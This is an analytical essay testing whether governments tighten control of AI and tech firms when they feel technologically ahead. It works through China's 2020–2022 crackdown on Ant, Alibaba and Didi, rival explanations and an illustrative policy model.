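# How a Government's View of Its Technological Standing Affects Its Control of AI Firms

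## The claim and how cases can test it

According to the standing hypothesis, governments tighten control over domestic technology firms when they feel ahead of rivals and loosen it when they feel behind. They exercise this control by writing product rules, restricting exports and foreign investment, buying shares, and occasionally nationalizing a whole company or industry. The hypothesis is one explanation for why control can tighten or loosen within a few years. For example, Chinese regulators fined and investigated the country's largest internet companies in 2020 and 2021, then softened their own draft rules for AI chatbots in 2023.

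The claim concerns perceived standing, which is what a country's leaders believe about its technological position relative to rivals. That belief may differ from any measured position, and a government can be wrong for years. The claim has drawn attention because of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Private companies build the leading ones, and officials in both Washington and Beijing increasingly treat those companies as national assets.

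### Where the idea comes from

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, used a version of the hypothesis to explain Chinese AI policy in July 2025. When China sees itself as technologically vulnerable, they argue, it uses technology to drive economic growth, and "when it feels strong, it reasserts control through heavy-handed ideological measures." They divide the record into four periods. In the "Go-Go Era", from 2017 to early 2020, Beijing thought it was catching up and combined heavy investment with very little regulation. In the "Crackdown Era", from 2020 to late 2022, it believed China had largely caught up, and it imposed record fines, opened investigations and issued new rules on algorithms. In the "Catch-Up Era", from late 2022 to early 2025, the shock of OpenAI's ChatGPT and a slumping economy led regulators to relax. In the "Crossroads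 Era", which began in early 2025, the success of R1, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, has restored confidence while the economy has stayed weak.

Singer and Sheehan's second driver is economic growth. A government can risk disrupting its technology companies when the economy is booming, but it needs them when youth unemployment is high and the property sector is in crisis. Singer and Sheehan write that growth and technological confidence moved together until 2025, then diverged for the first time since 2017.

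Their own figures fit that last statement badly. In the Go-Go Era, growth held at about 6.5 percent a year while officials thought Chinese AI was behind, so the two drivers already pointed in different directions, and regulation stayed light. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3 percent, although several of the harshest measures came in 2021, when growth rebounded to 8.4 percent. If anything, this favours perceived standing over growth, but only weakly. In 2017 the technology was new and regulators had hardly begun to build a framework for it, which may be enough to explain the light regulation.

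A larger difficulty is that the hypothesis came from these same periods, so the fact that it fits them is weak evidence for it. With two drivers and three turning points, it is also easy to construct a story that fits. Chinese policy up to early 2025 is still worth examining closely, mainly to see whether beliefs and measures came in the order the hypothesis requires. The fairer tests are what Beijing did afterwards and what other governments did with other strategic industries, such as atomic energy, computers and oil.

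Both kinds of test have limits. Singer and Sheehan forecast that after early 2025, renewed technological strength may lead China to tighten control again, unless its weak economy prevents this. Tighter control would then count as evidence for the role of confidence, and looser control as evidence for the role of growth, so the forecast rules out very little unless someone specifies in advance which factor should prevail. Testing the claim in other countries is limited because Singer and Sheehan make it only about China, whose ruling party has an unusual interest in what its citizens read. If the claim failed for the US or British government, that would refute the general version but not their reading of China.

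### Four kinds of control

"Control" covers measures that affect a firm in quite different ways. Conduct rules are laws and orders that limit what a firm may do, sell or publish at home, including fines and registration duties. Release review, which can be voluntary or required by law, belongs in the same group. Officials examine an AI model before the public can use it. Both kinds of measure act on the product and tend to slow the company down.

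Exit controls limit whether staff, capital, technology or whole companies can leave the country. A firm under strict exit controls may face almost no restrictions on what it sells at home.

A state's stake in a firm can range from a small shareholding to full ownership. One type of small shareholding is the golden share, which carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. Nationalization transfers a private firm or industry to full state ownership.

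A government can also direct a firm's work towards military or public use without owning any of the firm. It can demand priority for its own orders, move selected models into secure facilities, or decide who gets scarce chips and electricity.

These measures do not fit well on one scale from less control to more, because some of them weaken others. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a state which owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, impose liability rules or challenge anti-competitive conduct. On this view, a company might welcome a state holding of 1, 2 or 5 percent as political insurance, because the equity could cost it less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) cites Norway as a precedent, saying that the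 state's wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies and that the government's dependence on those companies has held back climate action. That is an assertion about one country with no comparison case, and a country that depends on oil might regulate oil companies lightly even if it owned no shares in them. The mechanism is still plausible, so researchers should check what happened to the rules before counting a share purchase as "more control".

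Ownership schemes themselves differ in purpose. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks separately which mechanisms would redistribute AI's economic gains and which would strengthen public oversight. A fund that collects dividends without ever voting its shares gives the state money but little influence over the firm.

Much of the current debate about the United States concerns what is usually called soft nationalization, which falls between ordinary regulation and state ownership. The state gains increasing control over privately owned AI labs through contracts, reviews, security rules and similar means. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, argues at length that seizing a company is only the extreme end of a continuum, and that the questions worth asking are who holds a model, who gets access to it and who decides on its release.

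According to the essay, Washington is likely to escalate its control of the labs in stages. Officials first monitor the labs through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. They then set conditions for permitting risky deployments and the release of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Next, they integrate the labs into government operations through classified development and guaranteed capacity. Nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures disappoint or after a crisis. One reason to expect this indirect route is that a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional law that no administration could settle quickly. It would also disrupt the cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals that the labs' business depends on.

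The essay uses the term "state steering" for China, where the government already has data rules, model registration, party channels and state-owned customers, and so has less need to own anything. Chinese firms start under heavier supervision than American ones, whatever either government believes about the race. Changes within a country over time are therefore more informative about the effect of those beliefs than comparisons of the level of control between countries.

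### An illustrative model

A small calculation helps to show what the standing hypothesis assumes. The numbers are invented, and they serve only as an illustration.

Suppose a state chooses an amount of control c, zero or more, to maximise

(b + s·v)c − c²/2

Here b is the direct benefit of a unit of control, such as effective censorship, fewer accidents or more revenue. The effect of that unit on how fast firms advance is s, which is negative if control slows them and positive if it speeds them up. The value that leaders put on speed is v. The last term, c²/2, is the cost of exercising control, and it climbs ever more steeply because each further measure needs more officials and meets more resistance. The state does best where one more unit of control would add exactly as much cost as benefit. Setting the derivative, b + s·v − c, equal to zero gives

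c* = b + s·v

Suppose v is 0.2 when leaders feel ahead and 0.5 when they feel behind. We can then compare a rule that slows firms with state finance that speeds them up.

| Instrument | Leaders feel ahead (v = 0.2) | Leaders feel behind (v = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that slows firms (s = −1, b = 0.6) | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| State finance that speeds firms (s = +1, b = 0.1) | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
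| Sum of the two | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The same loss of confidence cuts the rule by three quarters and doubles the finance. A single scale that added the two together would show no change and so hide both effects.

In general, a slide from ahead to behind changes c* by s multiplied by the rise in v. The standing hypothesis therefore needs two things at once: s must be below zero, and v must be higher when leaders feel behind. If control has no effect on speed, beliefs about the race make no difference. If control speeds firms up, a government that feels behind will want more of it. And if leaders prize speed most when they are in front, perhaps because they think a decisive lead is within reach, the rule in the table goes the wrong way, from 0.1 when ahead to 0.4 when behind. (Reversing both conditions would restore the right sign. But that would be a different theory, in which confident states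 tighten because tightening makes their firms faster.)

Neither condition is safe to assume. The sign of s can differ within a single kind of control. A minority stake that brings in new capital may speed a company up, while a full takeover may slow it down. The Cairo Review predicts that nationalization would slow Chinese labs, since a lab that lost its best researchers and had to report through a bureaucracy could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. As for v, a government that feels only a little behind may prize speed above everything, while one that feels hopelessly behind may give up and buy from abroad.

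The direct benefit b can also change, and this can outweigh the other effects. Suppose the technology becomes more dangerous while leaders feel behind, raising b for the rule from 0.6 to 1.0. The government then chooses a level of 0.5, higher than the 0.4 it chose when it felt ahead and safe. Weak growth instead acts through v, because a government desperate for jobs and investment values fast-moving firms more. Feeling behind has much the same effect, so the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

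Exit controls need separate treatment because, for them, b itself should rise with standing. A country with nothing worth copying has little to guard. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, writes that China spent four decades learning from the world and, having reached the frontier, must decide how much of its knowledge to share. If Beijing tightens its exit controls after a success, that would fit the broad pattern of control rising with confidence. It would not show that a confident government is more willing to slow down its own firms, which is what the hypothesis claims about conduct rules.

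### Rival explanations

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that a backward country industrialises differently from an advanced one because it lacks capital, skilled labour and entrepreneurs, and some other institution has to make up for them. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, explains that England could industrialise through the free market, France needed more intervention, Germany relied on large banks, and in Russia, the most backward of the four, the state had to do much of the work directly. Gerschenkron was writing about whole economies over decades, so his argument applies only loosely to beliefs about a single technology. Still, it predicts more state finance and ownership when governments are behind, which is the opposite of what the standing hypothesis predicts. Fishlow's main criticism is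 that Gerschenkron pays too little attention to the domestic interests competing to control the interventionist state, a concern that is relevant to any theory of this sort.

Political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor's theory of "creative insecurity" holds that innovation should be faster in countries where external threats outweigh domestic tensions, according to the summary on a Georgia Tech page about his book *The Politics of Innovation*. New technology creates losers, who use politics to slow it, and a foreign threat gives leaders a reason to override them. *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (Taylor 2018) scores countries from 1 (mostly domestic tension) to 5 (mostly external threat), using indicators such as strikes, inequality, dependence on imported food and energy, and past wars, and compares the scores with innovation rates from 1970 to 2010. The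 comparison shows only correlations with innovation and doesn't measure how governments treat firms. If the theory extends to control of firms, threatened governments should remove obstacles for their firms. The standing hypothesis leads to the same prediction when a threatened government also feels behind, which is often the case. The predictions differ for a country that leads but still feels threatened, which fairly describes the United States for much of the period since 1945.

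A simpler possibility is that governments tighten control as a technology becomes more dangerous. They regulate explosives and pathogens more tightly than furniture, regardless of which country leads in each. For AI, The Cairo Review lists developments that could push Washington towards tighter control, including a model that crosses a recognised threshold in cyber or biological capability, a major training run that officials learn about too late, growing military dependence on the technology, and a Chinese breakthrough. It suggests that the most important trigger for Beijing might be evidence that American or allied labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with incentives of their own. In both countries, then, a rival's success would bring tighter control, which is the opposite of what the standing hypothesis predicts.

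Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, described both governments in July 2026 as tightening control of frontier AI at the same time. Danger also explains this more simply than standing does, since the two governments could both be alarmed by what the newest models can do. Two rivals can't both be ahead on the same measure, but the case doesn't refute the hypothesis, because both can believe they are ahead, or each can look at the measure on which it does best.

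Finally, control may follow economic growth or domestic politics rather than technological standing. Singer and Sheehan already include growth as the second driver in their account. On politics, Adam Thierer, who opposes government control of AI, observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for such control in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes the American president's interest in government shares of AI companies to a desire for profit, which would apply equally in a country that was losing the race. For oil, another possible explanation is Raymond Vernon's argument that a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has invested capital it cannot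 easily withdraw.

### Reading beliefs and scoring cases

Testing the hypothesis requires evidence of what leaders believed, which is hard to get. Speeches are easy to date but unreliable, because a president may boast to impress investors or plead weakness to get a budget through a legislature. Official plans are somewhat better because governments commit money to them. China's 2017 AI plan made world leadership a goal for 2030, which implies that its drafters did not think the country had already achieved it. Internal records, such as cabinet minutes and intelligence estimates, are the best source, since officials wrote them for colleagues who had to act on them. Because archives open slowly, these records help with atomic energy in the 1940s but hardly at all with decisions made in 2026.

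Market shares and benchmark scores measure a country's technological position, so they are only indirect evidence of what its government believes about that position. Much of Singer and Sheehan's evidence for Chinese confidence before and during the crackdown is of this type: the dominance of Chinese firms in facial recognition, the country's lead in the number of AI research papers, and chips designed by Alibaba and Baidu. They also write that many in the party believed China had largely caught up with the United States. This claim is directly about belief, but they offer few dated statements from leaders to support it.

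Dates matter because it is easy to argue in a circle. An analyst sees a crackdown, concludes that the government must have felt strong, and then cites that feeling as the cause. To avoid this, the record has to show the belief before drafting of the policy began. China's regulation on deepfakes dates from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, yet Singer and Sheehan rightly place it in the Crackdown Era, since regulators had drafted it before ChatGPT came out. Its publication date alone would suggest that the government tightened its rules just after finding out that it was behind.

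A case supports the standing hypothesis if dated evidence shows that leaders felt ahead, a particular kind of control tightened afterwards, and the rival explanations predict a different result. A case in which leaders felt behind and then loosened control supports it under the same conditions. If danger or growth would have produced the same result, the case is consistent with the hypothesis but adds little support. A case counts against the hypothesis if a government felt behind and tightened its conduct rules, or felt ahead and relaxed them. If a government that felt behind increased state funding or ownership, that counts against the broad version, in which confident states absorb their firms, but does not affect the narrower claim about conduct rules. A case without dated evidence of what leaders believed is not scored, even if the account is persuasive.

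A test of the claim must also include periods when governments did not intervene. Historians tend to study crackdowns and nationalizations, and a list of only dramatic interventions will include many confident governments because confident governments are common. A government that felt securely ahead for a decade and left its firms alone is evidence against the hypothesis, and this is the kind of case most likely to be left out.

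## China's crackdown on technology companies, 2020 to 2022

### The permissive years

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for artificial intelligence. The plan's goal was for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 some Chinese technologies were to lead the world, and the core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) is an English version by DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

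Investment was already rising fast before the plan. Chinese start-ups received 11 percent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48 percent in 2017, when American start-ups received 38 percent, according to Singer and Sheehan. The plan came out more than halfway through 2017, so it can't explain much of that jump. Chinese governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and after the plan came out, officials steered this system of funds towards AI.

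Before the crackdown, regulators mostly left the large internet companies alone. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, attributes this in *Agility Over Stability* (2021) to government support for the sector, effective lobbying by the companies, and a slow bureaucracy. In a later interview with Project Syndicate, published in The Strategist as *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang said that for over a decade the authorities had let Alibaba and Tencent buy other companies with little scrutiny. Both had raised money abroad through a corporate structure of uncertain legality, and officials avoided reviewing mergers that involved it.

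The years before 2020 were less permissive than they look. China's Cybersecurity Law was passed in 2016 and took effect in 2017. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) finds that it reduced venture capital investment considerably. In 2018 officials began drafting the data security and personal information laws that later caught Didi. In 2019 the State Council published an agenda for online platforms that contained many of the later interventions, as a Leiden University lecturer points out in a DigiChina forum of specialists (2023). Even in the 2017 plan, the government promised some AI regulations by 2020 and the beginnings of a body of AI law by 2025. Some of the later control was therefore in preparation before 2020, when Singer and Sheehan say the mood changed.

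### The measures

| Date | Measure | Who imposed it | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Halt to Ant Group's listing, draft lending rules | Financial regulators, Shanghai Stock Exchange | Conduct rules |
| April 2021 | Fine on Alibaba | State Administration for Market Regulation | Conduct rules |
| April 2021 | 1 percent of a ByteDance unit | Three state entities, one of them a fund backed by the CAC | Ownership stake (golden share) |
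| July 2021 | End of for-profit school tutoring | Party Central Committee and State Council | Conduct rules |
| July 2021 to July 2022 | Investigation of Didi, then a fine | CAC | Conduct rules, partly exit controls |
| December 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | CAC and three other agencies | Conduct rules |
| November 2022 | Rules on deep synthesis | CAC and two ministries | Conduct rules |

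Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, controlled its financial affiliate, Ant Group. On October 24, 2020, he gave a speech to a finance conference in Shanghai. According to a translation by the newsletter Interconnected, Ma compared the Basel Accords, the international standards for bank capital, to a "seniors club", accused banks of a "pawnshop mentality" and said that "we cannot use yesterday's way to manage the future." The night before the speech, Ant had set the share price for its $34.5 billion listing, which would have been the largest in history.

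On November 2 the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma, and the authorities published draft rules for online lenders. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the summons and a change in the regulatory environment. The draft rules would have required a lender to fund at least 30 percent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Caixin's *Ant’s $34.5 Billion IPO Suspended in Shanghai and Hong Kong* (2020) reports that Ant's own subsidiaries had funded about 2 percent of the credit on its platforms, while partner institutions and buyers of securities funded the rest. If the 30 percent minimum had applied to all of that credit, Ant would have needed about fifteen times as much of its own money. Online lending made up 39.4 percent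 of Ant's revenue.

The lending rules were probably on their way before the speech, since officials are unlikely to have drafted detailed funding requirements in nine days. The speech, which many accounts treat as the cause, may well explain the abrupt timing. Because of the rules, Ant had to sell half of its lending business to state companies to raise capital and dilute its control, according to a Peterson Institute economist in DigiChina's forum.

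The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, next targeted Alibaba itself. It raided the company on December 24, 2020, and on April 10, 2021, fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for "picking sides", or forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. The fine was three times the previous record, which the American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid in 2015, but it was a smaller share of the company's sales. Alibaba paid 4 percent of its annual domestic sales, compared with 8 percent for Qualcomm and a legal maximum of 10 percent, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling* (2021). A legal expert who advised the State Council called the amount "relatively moderate" in the state press and said it reflected a policy of supporting the platform economy. Three days after the fine, regulators called in 34 large internet companies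 and gave them a month to correct their practices, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in the United States in mid-2021, reportedly after ignoring official warnings to wait. The CAC announced a cybersecurity review on July 2, within days of the listing, and Didi's app soon disappeared from Chinese app stores. A year later the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) translates the official statement, which lists 16 violations involving 64.7 billion pieces of personal information, including screenshots from users' photo albums and passengers' precise locations. The CAC withheld its findings on national security from the statement.

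Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the fine at more than 4 percent of Didi's annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5 percent. Alibaba's fine was less than half the maximum it faced. The two cases fell under different laws, but the contrast suggests that defying the government over a foreign listing mattered a good deal. Regulators fined Didi for misusing data in China, but the fine was also a warning to other companies with sensitive data not to list abroad, so it was partly an exit control. Didi had already withdrawn from the American exchange by then.

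Also in July 2021, the party's Central Committee and the State Council ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits. This conduct rule was so strict that it abolished the business. The order is hard to connect with technological standing, since China was not competing with the United States in school tutoring.

Golden shares, which Chinese officials call "special management shares", worked differently because they gave the state a role inside the company. In April 2021 three state entities bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit, which holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They paid 2 million yuan, about $300,000, according to company documents described by Financial Times reporters in the NZ Herald. At that price the state was clearly buying rights rather than supplying capital. The state could nominate one of three directors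 and chose Wu Shugang, a former CAC official, who could vote on strategy, investments and executive pay. The other two directors could outvote Wu on some business matters, but Wu had the right to appoint the editor-in-chief, in effect the company's head censor.

This method predates the crackdown. State bodies had used such shares in private news and content companies since 2015, and in 2016 the media regulator advised them to ask for at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content. A state fund took 1 percent of a unit of Weibo, a social network, in April 2020, half a year before Ma's speech. Yang and Goh (2021), reporting for Reuters, traced that holding to an investment fund that the CAC and the finance ministry had set up in 2016. The fund had also invested in the AI companies SenseTime and CloudWalk. This history fits a gradual extension of censorship to new media better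 than a sudden rise in confidence around 2020.

Only the last two measures dealt with AI directly. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and issued the final version in December with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the competition authority. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the rules to 2017, when the party objected to ByteDance's news apps because algorithms, not editors, decided what people read. The final rules require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and intervene manually in lists of trending topics. In response to public anger, they also protect delivery workers from punishing automated schedules. They forbid excessive price discrimination and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Developers of algorithms that can influence public opinion must register them with the government,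 disclose their training data and assess their own security.

The rules on deep synthesis cover text, images, audio and video that software generates or alters. They require material that could mislead the public to be labeled, users to give their real names, and the algorithm to be registered. The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, which promoted it as less alarming than "deepfakes". Officials completed the rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

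### Did leaders feel ahead?

Singer and Sheehan's case that confidence made the crackdown possible rests largely on market positions, research output and domestic chips. They cite the Atlantic Council and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on surveillance and on facial recognition, where SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market. Both are outside observers, and their publications came out in December 2020 and January 2022, after the Ant suspension. Chinese officials could see the same market positions, but that does not show what they concluded from them.

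In its 2017 plan, the State Council already described China as leading the world in voice and visual recognition and as second in AI publications and patents. It also acknowledged that China trailed developed countries overall and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The official claim to lead in facial recognition therefore dates from the start of the permissive years. If that lead made Beijing willing to regulate, Beijing should have been willing in 2017. The hypothesis therefore holds only if leaders changed their minds between 2017 and 2020 about the overall gap, and published statements showing such a change are hard to find.

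In October 2018 a computer vision scientist, Tan Tieniu, lectured China's senior lawmakers on AI. He urged them to set rational goals and said China should develop its own core technologies and devices, according to CCAS's *NPC Standing Committee Has Study Session on AI*, a note from an Indian research centre. Five days later the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on the subject. In CCAS's *Politburo Meeting on AI*, Xi Jinping describes AI as a starting point for "winning the initiative in international technological competition", which suggests he did not think China already had it. CSET's translators note that the Politburo held no other study session on AI until April 2025. The crackdown therefore passed without a study session on AI, the setting in which Xi would most naturally have assessed China's position in the field.

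The nearest substitute is a Politburo session on the digital economy in October 2021, three months after the CAC began investigating Didi. Its subject was wider than AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (2022) summarises Xi as calling for national independence in digital technologies. South China Morning Post's *In his own words, China's president outlines a vision of digital economy* quotes him as saying that China's digital economy was "big but not strong, fast but not superior" compared with those of other large countries. In the same text, he called for a focus on integrated circuits and for regulation to close loopholes, according to Communications Today. So at the height of the crackdown, Xi told colleagues that China was behind and that it should regulate more. This is evidence against the standing hypothesis, though it shouldn't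 carry too much weight because Chinese leaders often talk down their achievements to spur officials on.

US export restrictions gave Beijing good reason to feel vulnerable. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to foreign-made chips that relied on American technology. Chinese officials called such dependencies "chokepoints". At its annual conference on the economy in December 2020, the party set tasks for 2021 that included removing chokepoints in key technologies and preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase that became the slogan of the crackdown.

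The crackdown can't count in favour of the hypothesis without dated evidence that leaders felt ahead before they acted. The hypothesis could still hold if each sector is considered separately. Leaders may have felt secure about e-commerce and mobile payments, where Chinese companies were strong and faced little foreign competition at home, and insecure about chips. They then punished e-commerce and payment companies and subsidised chipmakers. That fits the Leiden lecturer's observation in DigiChina's forum that the campaign barely touched semiconductors, robotics, biotechnology or business software. But the facial recognition companies, which are the main evidence for China's lead in AI, weren't prominent targets either. Regulators went after companies with great market power, risky loans or sensitive data, and this explains their choice of targets without reference to how leaders saw China's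 technological standing.

### Other explanations

Most of the measures have their own obvious cause. Financial risk explains the Ant case well. When China's peer-to-peer lending industry collapsed, investors, many of them ordinary people, lost about 800 billion yuan, and financial regulators became nervous about anything similar. Data security explains much of the Didi case. Alibaba's rivals had complained for years about its exclusive contracts. Rules for delivery workers and the end of commercial tutoring fit Common Prosperity, Xi's drive against inequality. In a book passage quoted in an interview in The Strategist, Zhang writes that a desire to reduce inequality connects a number of seemingly random policies since 2020. An analyst at the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's forum that the crackdown was a collection of separate reforms, which officials grouped under the slogan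 about capital soon after the campaign began.

None of these explains why so many agencies acted within about a year. Strong growth, the second driver in Singer and Sheehan's account, might explain it. They say the high market value of technology companies also made the costs look bearable. But growth fits both the start and the end of the campaign poorly. The CAC fined Didi and completed the deep synthesis rules in 2022, when growth was down to 3.1 percent, although it had begun that work when growth was stronger. The political calendar might also explain the timing, since the party celebrated its centenary in July 2021 and Xi was preparing for a third term.

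Leaders may also have wanted to move money and engineers out of consumer internet companies and into hardware. In *High Wire*, Zhang (2024) finds that the crackdown steered investors towards the technologies China needs to overtake the United States. A specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, goes further in DigiChina's forum and calls the need for "hard" technology a driving force of the campaign. Chinese semiconductor companies raised $8.8 billion of venture capital in 2021, compared with $1.3 billion for American ones, according to eMarketer. State subsidies and American export controls would have drawn money into chips anyway, so this investment doesn't prove that regulators intended the shift.

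If leaders did intend this effect, they would have used control to speed up the technology they cared about, by making the alternatives less attractive, and they would have done so because they felt behind. The standing hypothesis assumes the opposite, that control slows such technology down. In *Agility Over Stability*, Zhang describes the effect similarly, writing that amid the technology conflict with the United States, the crackdown gave the government leverage to push companies towards more innovative work.

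Zhang's main explanation, however, is the structure of Chinese regulation, not the government's confidence in its technology. This structure has four groups of actors. The top leaders have great power but little expertise or time, so they delegate to regulators. When national policy favours innovation, regulators avoid tough action and don't report problems upwards. Companies lobby the leaders and play agencies off against each other. The public is unhappy, but censorship keeps its complaints quiet. Harm therefore builds up until it threatens social stability. The leaders then step in, every agency rushes to show its zeal, and no strong court restrains them. Zhang compares the result to "bang-bang control" in engineering, where a controller switches abruptly between two states, like a heater that is either fully on or off. *High Wire* presents the same idea as a model with three features: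 hierarchy, volatile enforcement and fragile markets, each leading to the next.

This account fits details that the other explanations leave out. The competition authority punished Alibaba mainly for conduct between 2015 and 2019, and the CAC dated the start of Didi's violations to June 2015. The companies had behaved this way for years before enforcement changed. Zhang also points out that American and European authorities were pursuing their own large technology companies at the time, so the speed and harshness of China's campaign need explaining more than the fact that it happened.

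Zhang's account also has weaknesses. The State Council's 2019 agenda for platforms shows that the leadership knew about many of the problems at least a year before the campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad news failed to reach the top. Zhang also doesn't specify how much harm must build up before leaders act. Similarly, Yukyung Yeo writes in a review of *High Wire* for *Pacific Affairs* that it remains unclear under what conditions AI regulation might swing from lax to strict. Yeo also doubts that the CAC is as short of capacity as Zhang believes, given its closeness to the party.

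Unlike the standing hypothesis, Zhang's theory predicts that regulators tighten control after a scandal or a build-up of public anger, whether or not the country has had a technological success. By 2020 China had experienced both technological success and a domestic crisis of this kind, so the crackdown can't show which theory is right. A period of great technological success without such a crisis would be a better test.

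### What the crackdown did to investment and firm value

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol, Zhou and Zhu, gives the best measurement of how the antitrust guidelines for platforms, which took effect on February 7, 2021, affected investment and the entry of new firms. Using data from 2020 to 2022, it compares changes in 41 industries where Alibaba, Tencent, Didi and other large platforms had been active with changes in 127 where they had not, a method called difference-in-differences. After the guidelines, monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66 percent relative to the others, and the entry of new firms fell by 17.37 percent. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding. Investors seem to have become cautious about anything near the platforms, even though weaker incumbents should have left more room for newcomers.

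The figures could overstate the damage to the economy as a whole. If each group receives 100 investments a month and the guidelines move ten of them from exposed to unaffected industries, the exposed group has 90 and the other has 110. That is a relative fall of 18 percent, although total investment hasn't changed. Rong and colleagues find little sign that investors took their money abroad, but a shift into domestic hardware would inflate the figures in this way. The exposed industries also faced the Didi investigation and new data laws in the same period, so the guidelines may not have caused all of the decline.

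The totals suggest that some such shift took place. Chinese start-ups raised a record $131 billion in 2021, while the crackdown cut about $1 trillion from the value of Chinese shares, according to eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. The large platforms suffered. Hiring at the biggest ride-hailing, e-commerce, gaming and social media companies was down 50 percent in December 2021 from a year earlier, according to data a Rhodium Group analyst cites in DigiChina's forum.

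The first big case began on December 24, 2020, with an investigation of Alibaba. In an event study, which looks at price movements in a short window around an announcement, researchers at City University of Hong Kong found that Alibaba's shares dropped significantly while its rivals' shares rose. Investors evidently expected competitors to gain from a case against one dominant company. If they had foreseen a campaign against the whole sector, the rivals' shares should have fallen too. Similar actions against American internet companies in the United States and Europe had only minor effects on share prices.

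These results support one assumption of the standing hypothesis, that tighter conduct rules slow the companies they affect, at least in consumer internet businesses. They also gave Beijing a reason to ease the crackdown that was unrelated to AI. Vice-Premier Liu He promised support for the platform economy in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

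## China's looser rules after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

### Relief for platform companies before ChatGPT

Liu He's promise of May 2022 followed two earlier ones. On March 16 a State Council committee that Liu chaired told regulators to finish their "rectification" of large platform companies "as soon as possible" and to make regulation predictable, according to Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022). Shanghai's main index had fallen by more than 12 percent in the first half of March, and an index of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong had fallen by 24 percent. Asia Society's *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground* attributes the falls to the war in Ukraine and new COVID-19 outbreaks, on top of the crackdown's earlier damage. Atlantic Council's *Beijing’s message to financial markets* also describes the committee's statement as a reaction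 to the selloff.

In April regulators ended a nine-month freeze on video game licences, partly to help the economy, according to Asia Financial. On April 29 the Politburo told officials to complete the rectification of the platforms, move to "regularized supervision" and draw up measures to support them. In the official account, translated in CSIS's *The Political Bureau of the CCP Central Committee Convenes (April 2022)* (2022), the Politburo blames the pandemic and the Ukraine crisis for the new risks to growth, jobs and prices. It also calls for faster progress towards technological self-reliance, but in a separate passage unrelated to the platforms.

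Some observers doubted that this was a retreat. The newsletter Sinocism read the March statement as a sign that the regulations would stay and that officials would carry them out better. MERICS's *Digital industry + Hong Kong's new Chief Executive + Economic downward spiral* reports that new rules on May 7 banned minors from sending virtual gifts on livestreams. Regulators fined Didi in July.

The technological shocks began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train large AI models. Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment judge that the restrictions had a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. At the time, however, the restrictions looked as if they might destroy Chinese AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November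 30. Around the same time, protests against lockdowns broke out in Chinese cities, and the government gave up its Zero COVID policy.

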